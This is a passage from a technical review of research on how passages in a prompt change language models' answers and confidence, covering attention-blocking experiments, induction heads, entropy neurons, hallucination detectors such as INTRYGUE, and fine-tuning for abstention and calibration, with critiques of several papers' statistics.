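Cheng and colleagues also translated the model's internal state at each layer into the most likely token at that point. For one prompt about Honda and the language of another work, the top token was "languages" in Llama's middle layers, "English" in later layers, and "Japanese" only in the last layer. This is consistent with the model moving from a class to a specific answer. But the class words were just as strong without any added text, so the model seems to build a class when it answers questions in general.

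A causal test stopped the last token of the prompt from attending to the added text in layers 17 and 24. Earlier tests had suggested that information from the text first reaches the last token at layer 17 and that layer 24 adds the most. The causal test used 1,000 prompts on which Llama had given an answer derived from the added text, and compared the result with blocking the same attention in randomly chosen layers.

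| Layers blocked | Probability of the answer from the added text | Probability of the answer from the question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| 17 and 24 | 13.1% | 14.8% |
| Two random lower layers | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Two random higher layers | 21.1% | 12.6% |

Blocking layers 17 and 24 had by far the largest effect, switching 465 of the 1,000 answers to ones based on the question. Blocking slightly different layers switched 437 answers in Mistral and 470 in Pythia. The added text therefore influences the answer through these layers.

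The reverse test showed a less specific effect. On prompts where the model had chosen a question-based answer, blocking attention to the question lowered that answer's probability from 35.2% to 26.8%. Blocking two random lower layers lowered it slightly more, to 25.7%.

#### Selecting a feature or adding up associations?

The blocking test shows where the information travels but not how the model combines it. A simpler possibility is that "Honda" raises the logits of everything associated with Japan, including "Tokyo" and "Japanese", while the question raises the logits of all languages. "Japanese" would then have the highest logit because it gets both boosts, without the model selecting any feature.

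Loose associations of this kind do affect models. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024), when a prompt said that a man likes yellow, GPT-4o gave his job as "school bus driver". The researchers call this semantic leakage and found it in 13 models. A man's favorite color isn't relevant to his job, so association seems a more natural explanation than selection of relevant features.

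The two explanations predict different logits for words the model doesn't choose. If associations simply add up, "Honda" should raise the logit of "Tokyo" equally whether the question calls for a language or a city. If the question controls which feature the model uses, the increase should be larger when it calls for a city. Measuring these logits across several kinds of question would help decide between the explanations.

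#### How confident are these answers?

Under either explanation, as in the mixture model, the added text should raise confidence when the model has no firm answer of its own and reduce it when the model has one.

The probabilities suggest that the model isn't very confident in many of these wrong answers. In the blocking tests, when the top answer came from the added text, its initial probability averaged 25.5%, compared with 35.2% when the top answer was based on the question. At 25.5%, repeated sampling would usually produce a different answer, so a measure of agreement between samples might flag the error.

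But these probabilities are for the first token, not the complete answer, and Cheng and colleagues didn't measure entropy or stated confidence. They also chose only prompts where both kinds of answer were in the top three. This excluded the prompts, about a tenth of the total, where all of Llama's top three answers came from the added text, and those may include the most confident errors.

Larger models made these substitutions about as often. In a smaller sample of prompts, Llama-3 70B put an answer from the added text first 24% of the time, compared with about 25% for the 8B model in the main test.

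## Which internal components raise and lower confidence when context is present?

A model can copy an answer from its prompt and still show low confidence in it, because attention heads do the copying while certain neurons near the output set how concentrated the next-token probabilities are.

### How an induction head copies

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it. For example, if "Todd Lincoln" appears in a prompt and "Todd" appears again later, an induction head raises the logit for "Lincoln" as the next token.

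To study how this works, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, trained a small transformer with two attention layers on lists of items and labels. The copying takes three steps:

1. A head in the first layer makes each token attend to the one before it. The position holding "Lincoln" now also stores the information that "Todd" came before it.
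2. When "Todd" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to the position that has "Todd" stored as its predecessor. It copies the token there, which is "Lincoln".
3. The output layer turns the copied information into a higher logit for "Lincoln".

One layer isn't enough, because "Lincoln" and the second "Todd" have no information in common until the first head has acted.

Muşat and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified version of this network, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Three of the 19 values ended up large, and they correspond to the three steps above. A network that could learn only those three values learned the task in much the same way, so the three steps are enough for this task. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, and the network has no feed-forward layers.

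In ordinary text, a token may have appeared earlier with several different continuations. In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a text about seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The text then mentioned the Alamo again and broke off after "San". An induction head in a late layer attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while one in an early layer attended about equally to both.

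They also tested sequences of random tokens in which the right continuation depended on the wider context. Ablating all the induction heads reduced the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance, while ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. In another test, they ablated a single head that attends to the previous token. An induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but it almost lost its ability to pick the ones from the right context.

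This could matter for distractors. If one passage says that Lincoln was born in 1809 and another says that his son was born in 1843, the phrase "was born in" has two continuations. A head that ignores the wider context would support both years, which could raise the entropy or even make 1843 the most likely answer. Saanum and colleagues measured attention and accuracy, not confidence, so this is only a prediction. Induction also can't explain every word a model picks up from its prompt, since the entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found boost even random words that follow no repeated pattern.

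Researchers find induction heads in a trained model by giving it a random sequence of $L$ tokens twice in a row. A head's induction score, as *INTRYGUE* defines it, is

$$\text{InductionScore} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \alpha_{L+j,\,1+j}$$

Here $\alpha_{L+j,\,1+j}$ is the attention that the $j$-th token of the second copy gives to the token after its first occurrence. A head with a score of 0.8 puts an average of 80% of its attention on that token, while an ideal induction head would put all of it there.

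### How entropy neurons flatten the distribution

Each layer of a transformer also has a feed-forward block made up of neurons. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running total that carries information through the network. After the last layer, the model normalizes this total by dividing it by a measure of its size, then multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get the logits.

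An entropy neuron adds a long vector to the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. The vector has little direct effect on the logits, but it increases the norm of the residual stream, so the normalization step divides by a larger number. All the logits shrink in proportion, and the probabilities become more even.

Suppose the running total in the Lincoln example has a length of 3, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The new length is 5, so normalization shrinks the logits to 60% of their former size. The probability of 1809 falls from 70% to 56%, and the entropy rises from 1.16 to 1.41 bits. Raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.67 would have the same effect, because temperature also divides every logit by the same number. The ranking of the answers doesn't change, so greedy decoding still gives 1809.

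#### Evidence for the mechanism

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out this mechanism, mainly in GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had noticed neurons in the model's last layer with large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. This was odd because training penalizes large weights, so weights that stay large should be useful.

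GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues found that the unembedding matrix shrinks about a dozen of them almost to zero, and that entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions.

In a causal test, researchers fixed a neuron's activation at its average value and measured the change in the model's loss, once with normalization working as usual and once with its denominator held constant. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two versions gave similar results. For six entropy neurons, holding the denominator constant removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. Most of these neurons' effect therefore passes through the normalization step.

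Researchers found entropy neurons in models from five families, all dating from 2024 or earlier. The largest, Llama 2 7B, has 7 billion parameters. Newer models use a normalization that skips one step but still divides by the size of the vector, so the same mechanism can work in them.

#### Why a model might learn to hedge

Stolfo and colleagues also examined repeated text, where induction heads are active. Entropy neurons raised the entropy of the output there, making the model less confident that the repetition would continue.

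This makes sense because the training loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose copying gives the right token 90% of the time. A model that gives the copied token a probability of 99.9% and the true alternative 0.1% has an average loss of about 1 bit. If it gives them 90% and 10% instead, its average loss is 0.47 bits. Neurons that lower confidence would raise the loss slightly when the copied token is right and lower it much more when the copied token is wrong.

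The same paper describes a second group, token frequency neurons, which change each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. They move the output toward or away from the overall token frequencies, which a model's predictions roughly follow when it has little other information. Unlike entropy neurons, they favor some tokens over others, so they can change which token is most likely.

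### Two opposing effects in retrieval

Stolfo and colleagues studied the link between induction heads and entropy neurons only in exactly repeated text and short natural repetitions. *INTRYGUE* tests whether the link also exists when a model answers from a passage, using four comparisons, each with randomly chosen components as a control.

| Comparison | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the five strongest induction heads and measure entropy | Entropy rises | Five random heads have less effect |
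| The same ablation, measured by the probability of the right answer | Probability falls | Five random heads have less effect |
| The same ablation, measured by the activation of entropy neurons | Activation usually falls | Almost no change with five random heads |
| Ablate the top 30 entropy neurons and measure entropy | Entropy falls | Almost no change with 50 random neurons |

The first two rows indicate that induction heads support right answers and make the model more confident in them. The last two suggest that the same heads also activate neurons that make it less confident. These experiments used CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short texts. The head ablations covered only right answers where the induction heads were especially active, so the results apply only to successful copying.

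Ablating the heads removes both their direct support for the answer and their activation of the entropy neurons. Entropy rises overall in the first row, so the direct support must have the larger effect. The Lincoln example can illustrate this with invented numbers.

| Step | Probability of 1809 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 70% | 1.16 |
| Copying from a passage adds 2 to the logit for 1809 | 95% | 0.36 |
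| Entropy neurons also shrink all logits to 60% | 81% | 0.89 |

The passage still makes the model more confident, but less than copying alone would have. A detector that flags any answer with entropy above 0.8 bits would wrongly flag this one, which is correct and comes from the passage.

The real size of this offset is unknown because the researchers didn't separate the two routes by ablating the induction heads while holding the entropy neurons at their original activation.

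These results help explain why correct answers taken from a passage can look uncertain. They don't explain confident errors caused by irrelevant text, because the entropy neurons lower confidence. Induction heads might contribute to such errors by copying a wrong answer, but the ablations didn't test that case.

#### A score that combines entropy and attention

To correct for the false alarms, *INTRYGUE* multiplies the entropy by the SinkRate, a measure of how inactive the induction heads are. When a head has nothing to copy, its attention tends to concentrate on a single uninformative token, such as a punctuation mark or a line break. The SinkRate is the highest average attention that any one position in the text receives from the tokens of the response.

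If a head copies a six-token phrase and attends fully to a different position for each token, each position gets one-sixth of the attention on average, so the SinkRate is about 0.17. If the head instead attends fully to the same comma for all six tokens, the SinkRate is 1.

Hallucinated answers had a higher SinkRate in the four settings tested, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73, so a high SinkRate is a moderately good sign that an answer doesn't come from the passage.

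SinkRate should work less well for short answers. If the response is a single token, a head that copies it perfectly puts all its attention on one position and has a SinkRate of 1, the same as a head that copies nothing. On CoQA, the median response was two to five words.

The combined score for a prompt $P$ and response $R$ is

$$\text{INTRYGUE}(P,R) = f(s_1,\dots,s_k)\cdot g(e_1,\dots,e_n)$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the SinkRates of the $k$ strongest induction heads, and $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the entropies at the $n$ response tokens. One version uses the average for both $f$ and $g$. The other uses the lowest SinkRate and the highest entropy. An entropy of 2 gives a score of 0.4 when the SinkRate is 0.2, and 1.8 when it is 0.9.

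The researchers tested six open models from 2023 to 2025, with 4 to 13 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for detecting hallucinations with plain entropy, followed by the AUROC with the combined score. The CoQA results are based on averages, while those for XSum, where models write one-sentence summaries of news articles, are based on the lowest SinkRate and the highest entropy.

| Model | CoQA | XSum |
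|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 → 0.82 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.66 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.80 → 0.81 | 0.57 → 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 0.62 → 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.68 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.58 → 0.62 |

The average gain is about 0.01 on CoQA and 0.045 on XSum. Results varied by 0.02 to 0.08 between random splits of the data, so most individual differences are too small to distinguish from chance, though nearly all are in the same direction. The better of the two versions matched or beat the strongest of 15 other detection methods in most settings.

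The gain on CoQA is small partly because about a tenth of the responses are just "yes" or "no", which a model usually can't copy from the passage. Among these responses, the combined score wrongly flagged more correct answers than average entropy did. For Llama-3.1-8B, the false alarm rate was 43% with the combined score and 31% with average entropy.

Better detection doesn't confirm the proposed mechanism, because multiplying entropy by any other signal that predicts hallucinations could help even if entropy neurons played no part. On long answers to web search questions, maximum entropy scored 0.62 for Llama-2-13B, the SinkRate alone scored 0.72, and the two combined scored 0.73, so almost all of the improvement came from using the SinkRate in place of entropy rather than to correct it.

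*INTRYGUE* also compares the two signals for Qwen3-8B on CoQA. Of the answers that entropy flagged as hallucinations and the SinkRate didn't, only 8.1% were hallucinated. This is weaker evidence of false alarms than it seems, because only 14.6% of all Qwen's answers were hallucinated, so flagging answers at random would have been wrong about 85% of the time.

The score has the same weakness as the correction that Soudani and colleagues derived from their axioms. If a model copies a wrong answer from a false passage, its induction heads are active and the score goes down. The researchers acknowledge that their method measures whether an answer follows the passage, not whether it is true.

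### How much a passage supports each choice

Induction heads are only one way a passage can affect an answer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much part of a prompt contributes through all attention heads combined in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

They use "out-of-context hallucination" to mean an answer that departs from the evidence in the prompt. Such an answer can still be true, unlike a context-induced hallucination.

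The comparison used pairs of prompts that differed in only one span of text. In some pairs the span was evidence, which might support the answer 2024 in one prompt and 2029 in the other. In others it was a rule, such as an instruction to answer in a particular format. The rest of the prompt and the part of the response already written stayed the same, so any change in the next token's probability had to come from the altered span.

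#### Splitting the effect into parts

The output of attention at any position is a sum of contributions from earlier positions. Keeping only the terms from a span $S$ gives that span's contribution at layer $\ell$ and position $i$:

$$B_{\ell,i} = \sum_a \sum_{s \in S} \alpha^{(a)}_{i \leftarrow s}\, V^{(a)}_{\ell,s}\, W^{(a)}_O$$

For each attention head $a$, $\alpha$ is how much position $i$ attends to position $s$, $V$ is the information available at $s$, and $W_O$ converts that information into the form the rest of the network uses.

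Let $\Delta B_{\ell,i}$ be the difference in this contribution between the two prompts, and let $g_{\ell,i}$ measure how sensitive the token's log-probability is to it. The change in log-probability is then approximately

$$\delta \approx \sum_{\ell,i} \lVert g_{\ell,i}\rVert \, \lVert \Delta B_{\ell,i}\rVert \cos\theta_{\ell,i}$$

where $\theta_{\ell,i}$ is the angle between $g_{\ell,i}$ and $\Delta B_{\ell,i}$. A positive cosine means that the contribution makes the token more likely, and a negative one means that it makes it less likely.

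A passage has a large effect through this route only if its contributions are large enough and mostly have the same sign. For example, if three layers contribute +0.8, +0.5 and −0.2, the total is +1.1 and the token becomes about three times as likely. If they contribute +0.8, −0.5 and −0.3, the total is zero, even though the passage has affected every layer.

These two conditions follow from the formula, but the formula may not describe real models accurately because it leaves out indirect routes and treats the network as locally linear. Chen and colleagues found that it tracked the size of the exact changes well, with median rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.94 within responses. It also got the overall direction right for 77–97% of responses.

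The largest contributions came from the middle and later layers. In deeper layers, a span's contribution changed more, but the output was less sensitive to that change, so the product of change and sensitivity peaked between the first and last layers.

#### Restoring the original behavior

Chen and colleagues also calculated the difference between the model's internal states at the end of the two prompts in each pair. When they added this difference to the state for the altered prompt, the model's next token returned to what it had been with the original prompt in 98% of cases for rules and 81% for evidence. Two kinds of control vector restored the original token in only 8–15% of cases for rules and 21–34% for evidence.

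The high rates are partly expected, because adding the exact difference between two states to one of them produces the other, so the model continues with the original state at that position. The result could still differ, because later layers can attend to the altered span again. The high rates therefore show that much of the needed information had already reached the end of the prompt. The lower rate for evidence may mean that the models read some facts from the passage later.

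A more specific test replaced only the span's direct attention contribution. This recovered 74–88% of the span's effect on the response's log-probability for rules and 86–94% for evidence. Replacing contributions from other positions recovered almost nothing.

#### Weakening the evidence

Another experiment used cases where the models had stated a fact correctly from a passage. The researchers gradually reduced the passage's contribution and measured confidence as the log-probability of the right token minus that of its strongest competitor, so a negative value means the competitor is more likely. The table gives the median.

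| Share of the contribution removed | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.70 | 15.91 | 5.06 |
| 25% | 14.04 | 15.54 | 4.84 |
| 50% | 7.88 | 12.62 | 2.01 |
| 75% | 1.66 | 0.96 | −4.62 |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.98 | −9.28 |

Removing a quarter of the evidence's contribution made little difference, but removing three-quarters took away most of the models' confidence. When the researchers removed the whole contribution, 44–88% of the tokens changed, compared with 0–4% when they removed contributions from text that wasn't evidence. Passages with the answer can therefore raise confidence in that answer directly, through attention.

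A competing passage can lower confidence in the same way. When two sources gave different answers and the prompt marked one as primary, reducing the other source's contribution raised the margin for the primary source's answer by 3.3 to 5.3. This is direct evidence that candidate answers compete, which is one explanation for why distracting text makes a model less confident.

Partly matching facts seem to work less directly. Chen and colleagues used two-step questions from MuSiQue in which one passage supplied the intermediate fact and another the answer. Removing the first passage lowered the margin for the right answer by 1.1 to 2.0, but reducing that passage's direct contribution when the model answered changed the margin by only 0.43 at most. The intermediate fact probably affects the answer indirectly, by changing how the model processes the rest of the prompt. Chen and colleagues measured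 support only for the right answer, so the test doesn't show whether such a fact can also strengthen a wrong one.

#### Reversing failed choices

If a model departs from the evidence because the passage's contribution is too weak, strengthening that contribution should correct some errors. Chen and colleagues took cases where a model had chosen the wrong token and added the span's contribution again, multiplied by a weight. Some cases came from their own tasks and others from RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with labeled hallucinations. For RAGTruth, the models continued each output from just before the wrong fact. The table shows how often the supported token became the most likely one.

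| Weight | Evidence: their own tasks | Evidence: RAGTruth | RAGTruth, random vector | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 28.2% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 17.5% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 41.7% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 16 | 38.8% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 0% |

Strengthening the evidence corrected up to 44% of the errors in the researchers' own tasks and about a third of those from RAGTruth. It corrected none of the failures to follow a rule.

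The main difference seems to be how far behind the right token started. The median starting margin was −3.0 for evidence in the study's own tasks, −5.4 for RAGTruth and −14.6 for rules. If the margin is $m$ and each unit of weight raises it by $S$, the weight needed to reverse the choice is about $-m/S$. For example, if $m = -3$ and $S = 1.5$, the weight needed is 2. Predictions based on this formula matched the outcome in 79% of cases.

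A margin of −5.4 means the leading wrong token was about 220 times as likely as the one the passage supported. By this measure, many of the hallucinations from RAGTruth were confident errors, even though the evidence was in the prompt. The method shows that the passage gave the right token too little support, but it doesn't show whether the support for the wrong token came from the weights, the rest of the prompt or the text already written.

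All of these experiments used prompts containing evidence for the right answer, so they don't show whether irrelevant text raises confidence in a wrong answer through the same mechanism.

### Recognizing a name without knowing the answer

The components described so far affect which answer leads and by how much. Others affect whether the model answers or declines. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described one such mechanism in their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts.

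A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever a user asks the model something. These features promote replies such as an apology for not having the information. If the question names someone the model recognizes, "known entity" features suppress them, and the model answers.

The model declined to say which sport a man called Michael Batkin plays, but correctly answered "basketball" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, its replies sometimes suggested uncertainty.

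A parametric hallucination can occur when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave a famous one on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

The evidence supports this mechanism but suggests it is incomplete. Activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activity to have interesting effects.

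The mechanism removes the option of declining, so the model gives its best guess without a warning. It doesn't make any particular wrong answer more likely than another. This looks more like a lower threshold for answering than higher confidence, since the model's probabilities could still be spread over many papers while its reply sounds certain.

#### Could a passage make a name seem familiar?

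Added text might suppress the default refusal in the same way. Suppose a passage describes Michael Batkin's childhood and hometown but doesn't mention a sport. If those details activate the known-entity features, the model might name a sport it would otherwise have declined to guess. This would help explain why models abstain less often when they have retrieved text, even if the text doesn't contain the answer.

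This is a hypothesis. The Anthropic experiments compared familiar and unfamiliar names, not the same name with and without a passage. Pagadala and colleagues found higher answer rates with partial evidence, which fits the hypothesis but doesn't test it.

To test whether familiarity reduces refusals, researchers could ask about an invented person after a passage about that person, a passage of equal length about someone else, or no passage. If familiarity is the cause, the passage about the person should do more than the other passage to activate the known-entity features, weaken the "can't answer" features and reduce refusals. Suppressing the known-entity features should then bring the refusals back. If refusals fell equally with both passages, the cause would more likely be the presence of text or the format of the prompt.

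## What does fine-tuning change?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers have used it to make models ignore irrelevant text, decline to answer when the text is insufficient, and state confidence that matches their accuracy. A model can learn one of these without the others. Suppose a model is told that Lincoln's son was born in 1843 and then asked when Lincoln himself was born. If it answers 1811 with 95% confidence, it has ignored the irrelevant date but is still wrong and overconfident. If it answers 1843 with 5% confidence, the irrelevant date has misled it, but its low confidence correctly indicates that the answer is probably wrong. A model that declines every question avoids both errors, but it never gives a useful answer.

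### Training models to ignore distractors

In an early attempt, Yoran and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents. According to Joren and colleagues, a language classifier decided which documents were relevant, and its scores affected only the mixture. Later methods added harder kinds of noise. RAAT, for example, used adversarial training, which adapts the noise to the model's weaknesses. But *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods were mainly designed to produce right answers, not well-calibrated confidence.

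The same is true of the training experiments by Lee and colleagues. They built a dataset in which each question comes with a distractor, a helpful hint, both or neither, and used it to train three open models from 2025. In supervised training, a model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts, and a reward makes the successful ones more likely. One version of the reward depended only on the final answer, while another also depended on whether the model copied or paraphrased the useful part of the prompt as it reasoned.

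The table shows average scores with hard distractors over the benchmark's 11 datasets.

| Model | No training | Supervised | Answer reward | Answer and evidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |

Supervised training made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during new training. That is plausible, but their table comparing the methods only gives scores for prompts with distractors. If supervised training also lowered scores on prompts without distractors, the models may have become worse at the tasks themselves rather than easier to distract.

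Reinforcement learning worked better, though the paper's percentages exaggerate some of the gains. It reports a 306% improvement for the DeepSeek model with both rewards, again using a harmonic mean. That mean depends heavily on the lowest scores, and the lowest one here, on TauBench Retail, rose from 0.8 to 7.2. With an ordinary average, the gain is 58%. The paper also gives Qwen3-4B an average of 55.5 with random documents, but the harmonic mean of its 11 scores is about 44.7, which would make the gain 25% instead of 55%.

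The reward for finding evidence added only about 2 points with hard distractors. On all three retrieval datasets, the DeepSeek model did slightly worse with both rewards than with the answer reward alone (30.3 versus 34.3 on MuSiQue, for example).

Lee and colleagues found that entropy rises with the number of distractors, but they don't report repeating that test on the trained models. A model that has learned to answer correctly despite distractors could still be less certain when they are present.

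### Training models to abstain

Joren and colleagues tried to teach Mistral-7B, an open model from 2024, to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. They sampled 2,000 questions with passages from MuSiQue and did the same for HotpotQA, then made three versions of each training set:

- The first kept the correct answer for every question.
- The second replaced the answers to 400 randomly chosen questions with "I don't know".
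- The third did the same for 400 questions whose context was insufficient.

They trained the model with LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additions to them. Every test prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model was uncertain. The results in the table are percentages.

| Version | MuSiQue: right | Abstained | Wrong | HotpotQA: right | Abstained | Wrong |
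|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no passages | 6.6 | 29.8 | 63.6 | 32.0 | 7.6 | 60.4 |
| Untrained, with passages | 28.8 | 11.8 | 59.4 | 46.6 | 9.2 | 44.2 |
| Trained on correct answers | 31.4 | 0 | 68.6 | 43.4 | 0 | 56.6 |
| "I don't know" at random | 23.0 | 1.2 | 75.8 | 41.6 | 0.8 | 57.6 |
| "I don't know" for insufficient context | 23.0 | 2.2 | 74.8 | 41.2 | 2.0 | 56.8 |

All the trained versions abstained less and gave more wrong answers than the untrained model did when given passages. Adding "I don't know" examples raised abstention by only 1 or 2 points compared with training on correct answers alone, and on MuSiQue it lowered the share of right answers by over 8 points. Choosing the examples by their context instead of at random changed results by about 1 point.

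Joren and colleagues concluded in their paper that fine-tuning could probably improve abstention but that nobody yet had a reliable way to do it. They wrote more bluntly in slides from February 2025 that "fine-tuning does not really work."

However, the experiment may have done little to encourage abstention. About 56% of the HotpotQA questions in the pool Joren and colleagues sampled had insufficient context, or roughly 1,120 of the 2,000 training examples. Even the third training set changed only 400 of these, so it still taught the model to answer in almost two-thirds of the cases where the passages lacked the answer. Training was also unstable, and different saved versions of the model behaved very differently. The researchers kept the version with the most right answers, without giving any credit for abstaining.

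The results for the untrained model are also useful because it could decline to answer both with and without passages. Adding passages reduced abstention by 18 points on MuSiQue but raised it slightly on HotpotQA. Wrong answers also became slightly less common on MuSiQue, so the fall in abstention came with more right answers. The prompts still differed in that one told the model to use its own knowledge and the other told it to use the document.

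#### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Teaching a model to give correct answers that it has no basis for may encourage hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination rates at first but raise them later.

This could have affected Joren and colleagues' experiment. Mistral answered only 6.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly without passages, so many of the answers it was trained to give when the context was insufficient were probably new to it. It may have learned to produce specific answers even without grounds for them. Joren and colleagues didn't test this explanation, which would require removing the unknown answers from the training set and repeating the experiment.

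Some later methods avoid the problem by training a model on its own answers. Liu and colleagues did so for stated confidence.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after training because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would therefore average 0.3 points by guessing and none by declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

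They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is above zero, the score for declining, only if $p > t$. With no penalty, a model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 points on average by answering. With a threshold of 50%, the penalty is 1 point and it gains 0.2. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points and it loses 0.6, so it should decline. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

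Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive to guess. If a search for Lincoln's year of birth returns only the passage about his son, a model still scores better on a right-or-wrong test by guessing than by saying that the passage lacks the answer. Better search makes such cases rarer but doesn't change which response scores higher.

The argument explains why a model might have a low threshold for answering. But right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing equally with and without a passage, so the argument doesn't explain why a model might decline without a passage and answer when given an insufficient one.

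The argument is also mainly mathematical. Kalai and colleagues reprint plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, as evidence that post-training can affect calibration. But post-training changes many things at once, so the plots can't show how much grading contributed. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without.

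### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Liu and colleagues trained four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to correct the overconfidence they had measured when they added passages. They based the training on three rules. If the passages contradict each other, the model should rely on its own knowledge, because it can't determine which passage is true. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should answer as if it had none.

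Each model generated its own training examples from HotpotQA questions, each with three passages. It judged whether each passage answered the question and whether the passages together pointed to one answer, then gave an answer and its confidence as a percentage. Liu and colleagues sampled several responses to each question and discarded those that misjudged the passages or didn't apply the rules. From the rest, they chose the one with the lowest Brier score, $(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. About 2,000 examples remained, divided equally among three types: conflicting passages, a good passage with unhelpful ones, and unhelpful passages only.

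Picking single responses by Brier score, where lower is better, favors extreme confidence. If a model gets a question right half the time, the ideal confidence is 50%, which scores 0.25. A right answer at 95% confidence or a wrong one at 5% scores 0.0025, so this filter would pick either of them over a response at 50%.

The table averages the results over the four models and four question sets. The first pair of columns uses the controlled passages, and the second uses passages from a real search system.

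| Method | Controlled: calibration error | AUROC | Real search: calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Training without the reasoning | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Full training | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

The paper's main reported gains are 10.9% "in-domain" and 8.0% "out-of-domain". These are percentage-point drops in calibration error, equivalent to relative reductions of 27% and 29%. The labels are misleading, because the "in-domain" figure includes three question sets that weren't used in training, and "out-of-domain" means that the models received five passages instead of three. Calibration improved more on one of those three sets, Natural Questions, than on HotpotQA. The test with real search results is more demanding, and the error fell most there.

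Even after training, each model's average calibration error on the controlled passages was between 0.26 and 0.34, above the 0.25 limit that Liu and colleagues cite for satisfactory calibration. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for three of the four models.

#### Better judgment or lower numbers?

An overconfident model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence. When the rules were only in the prompt, they may have done little more than cause this, but the prompt still accounts for about half of the total reduction in error on the controlled passages.

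Full training also made the models better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.73, and lowering every score by the same amount can't raise AUROC.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is an exception to the average. With real search results, full training cut its calibration error from 0.429 to 0.286, but its AUROC only rose from 0.684 to 0.685. Its confidence scores came closer to its accuracy but separated right answers from wrong ones hardly any better than before. For Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.812.

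A model can also rank its answers better without judging every passage carefully. For example, a model might detect only whether its passages contradict each other. Suppose the passages agree for half of its questions and conflict for the other half, and it answers 80% of the first group and 30% of the second correctly. If it always states 80% confidence when the passages agree and 30% when they conflict, its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is about 0.75, although its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. Reporting AUROC separately for each kind of context would show how much of the improvement comes from such shortcuts.

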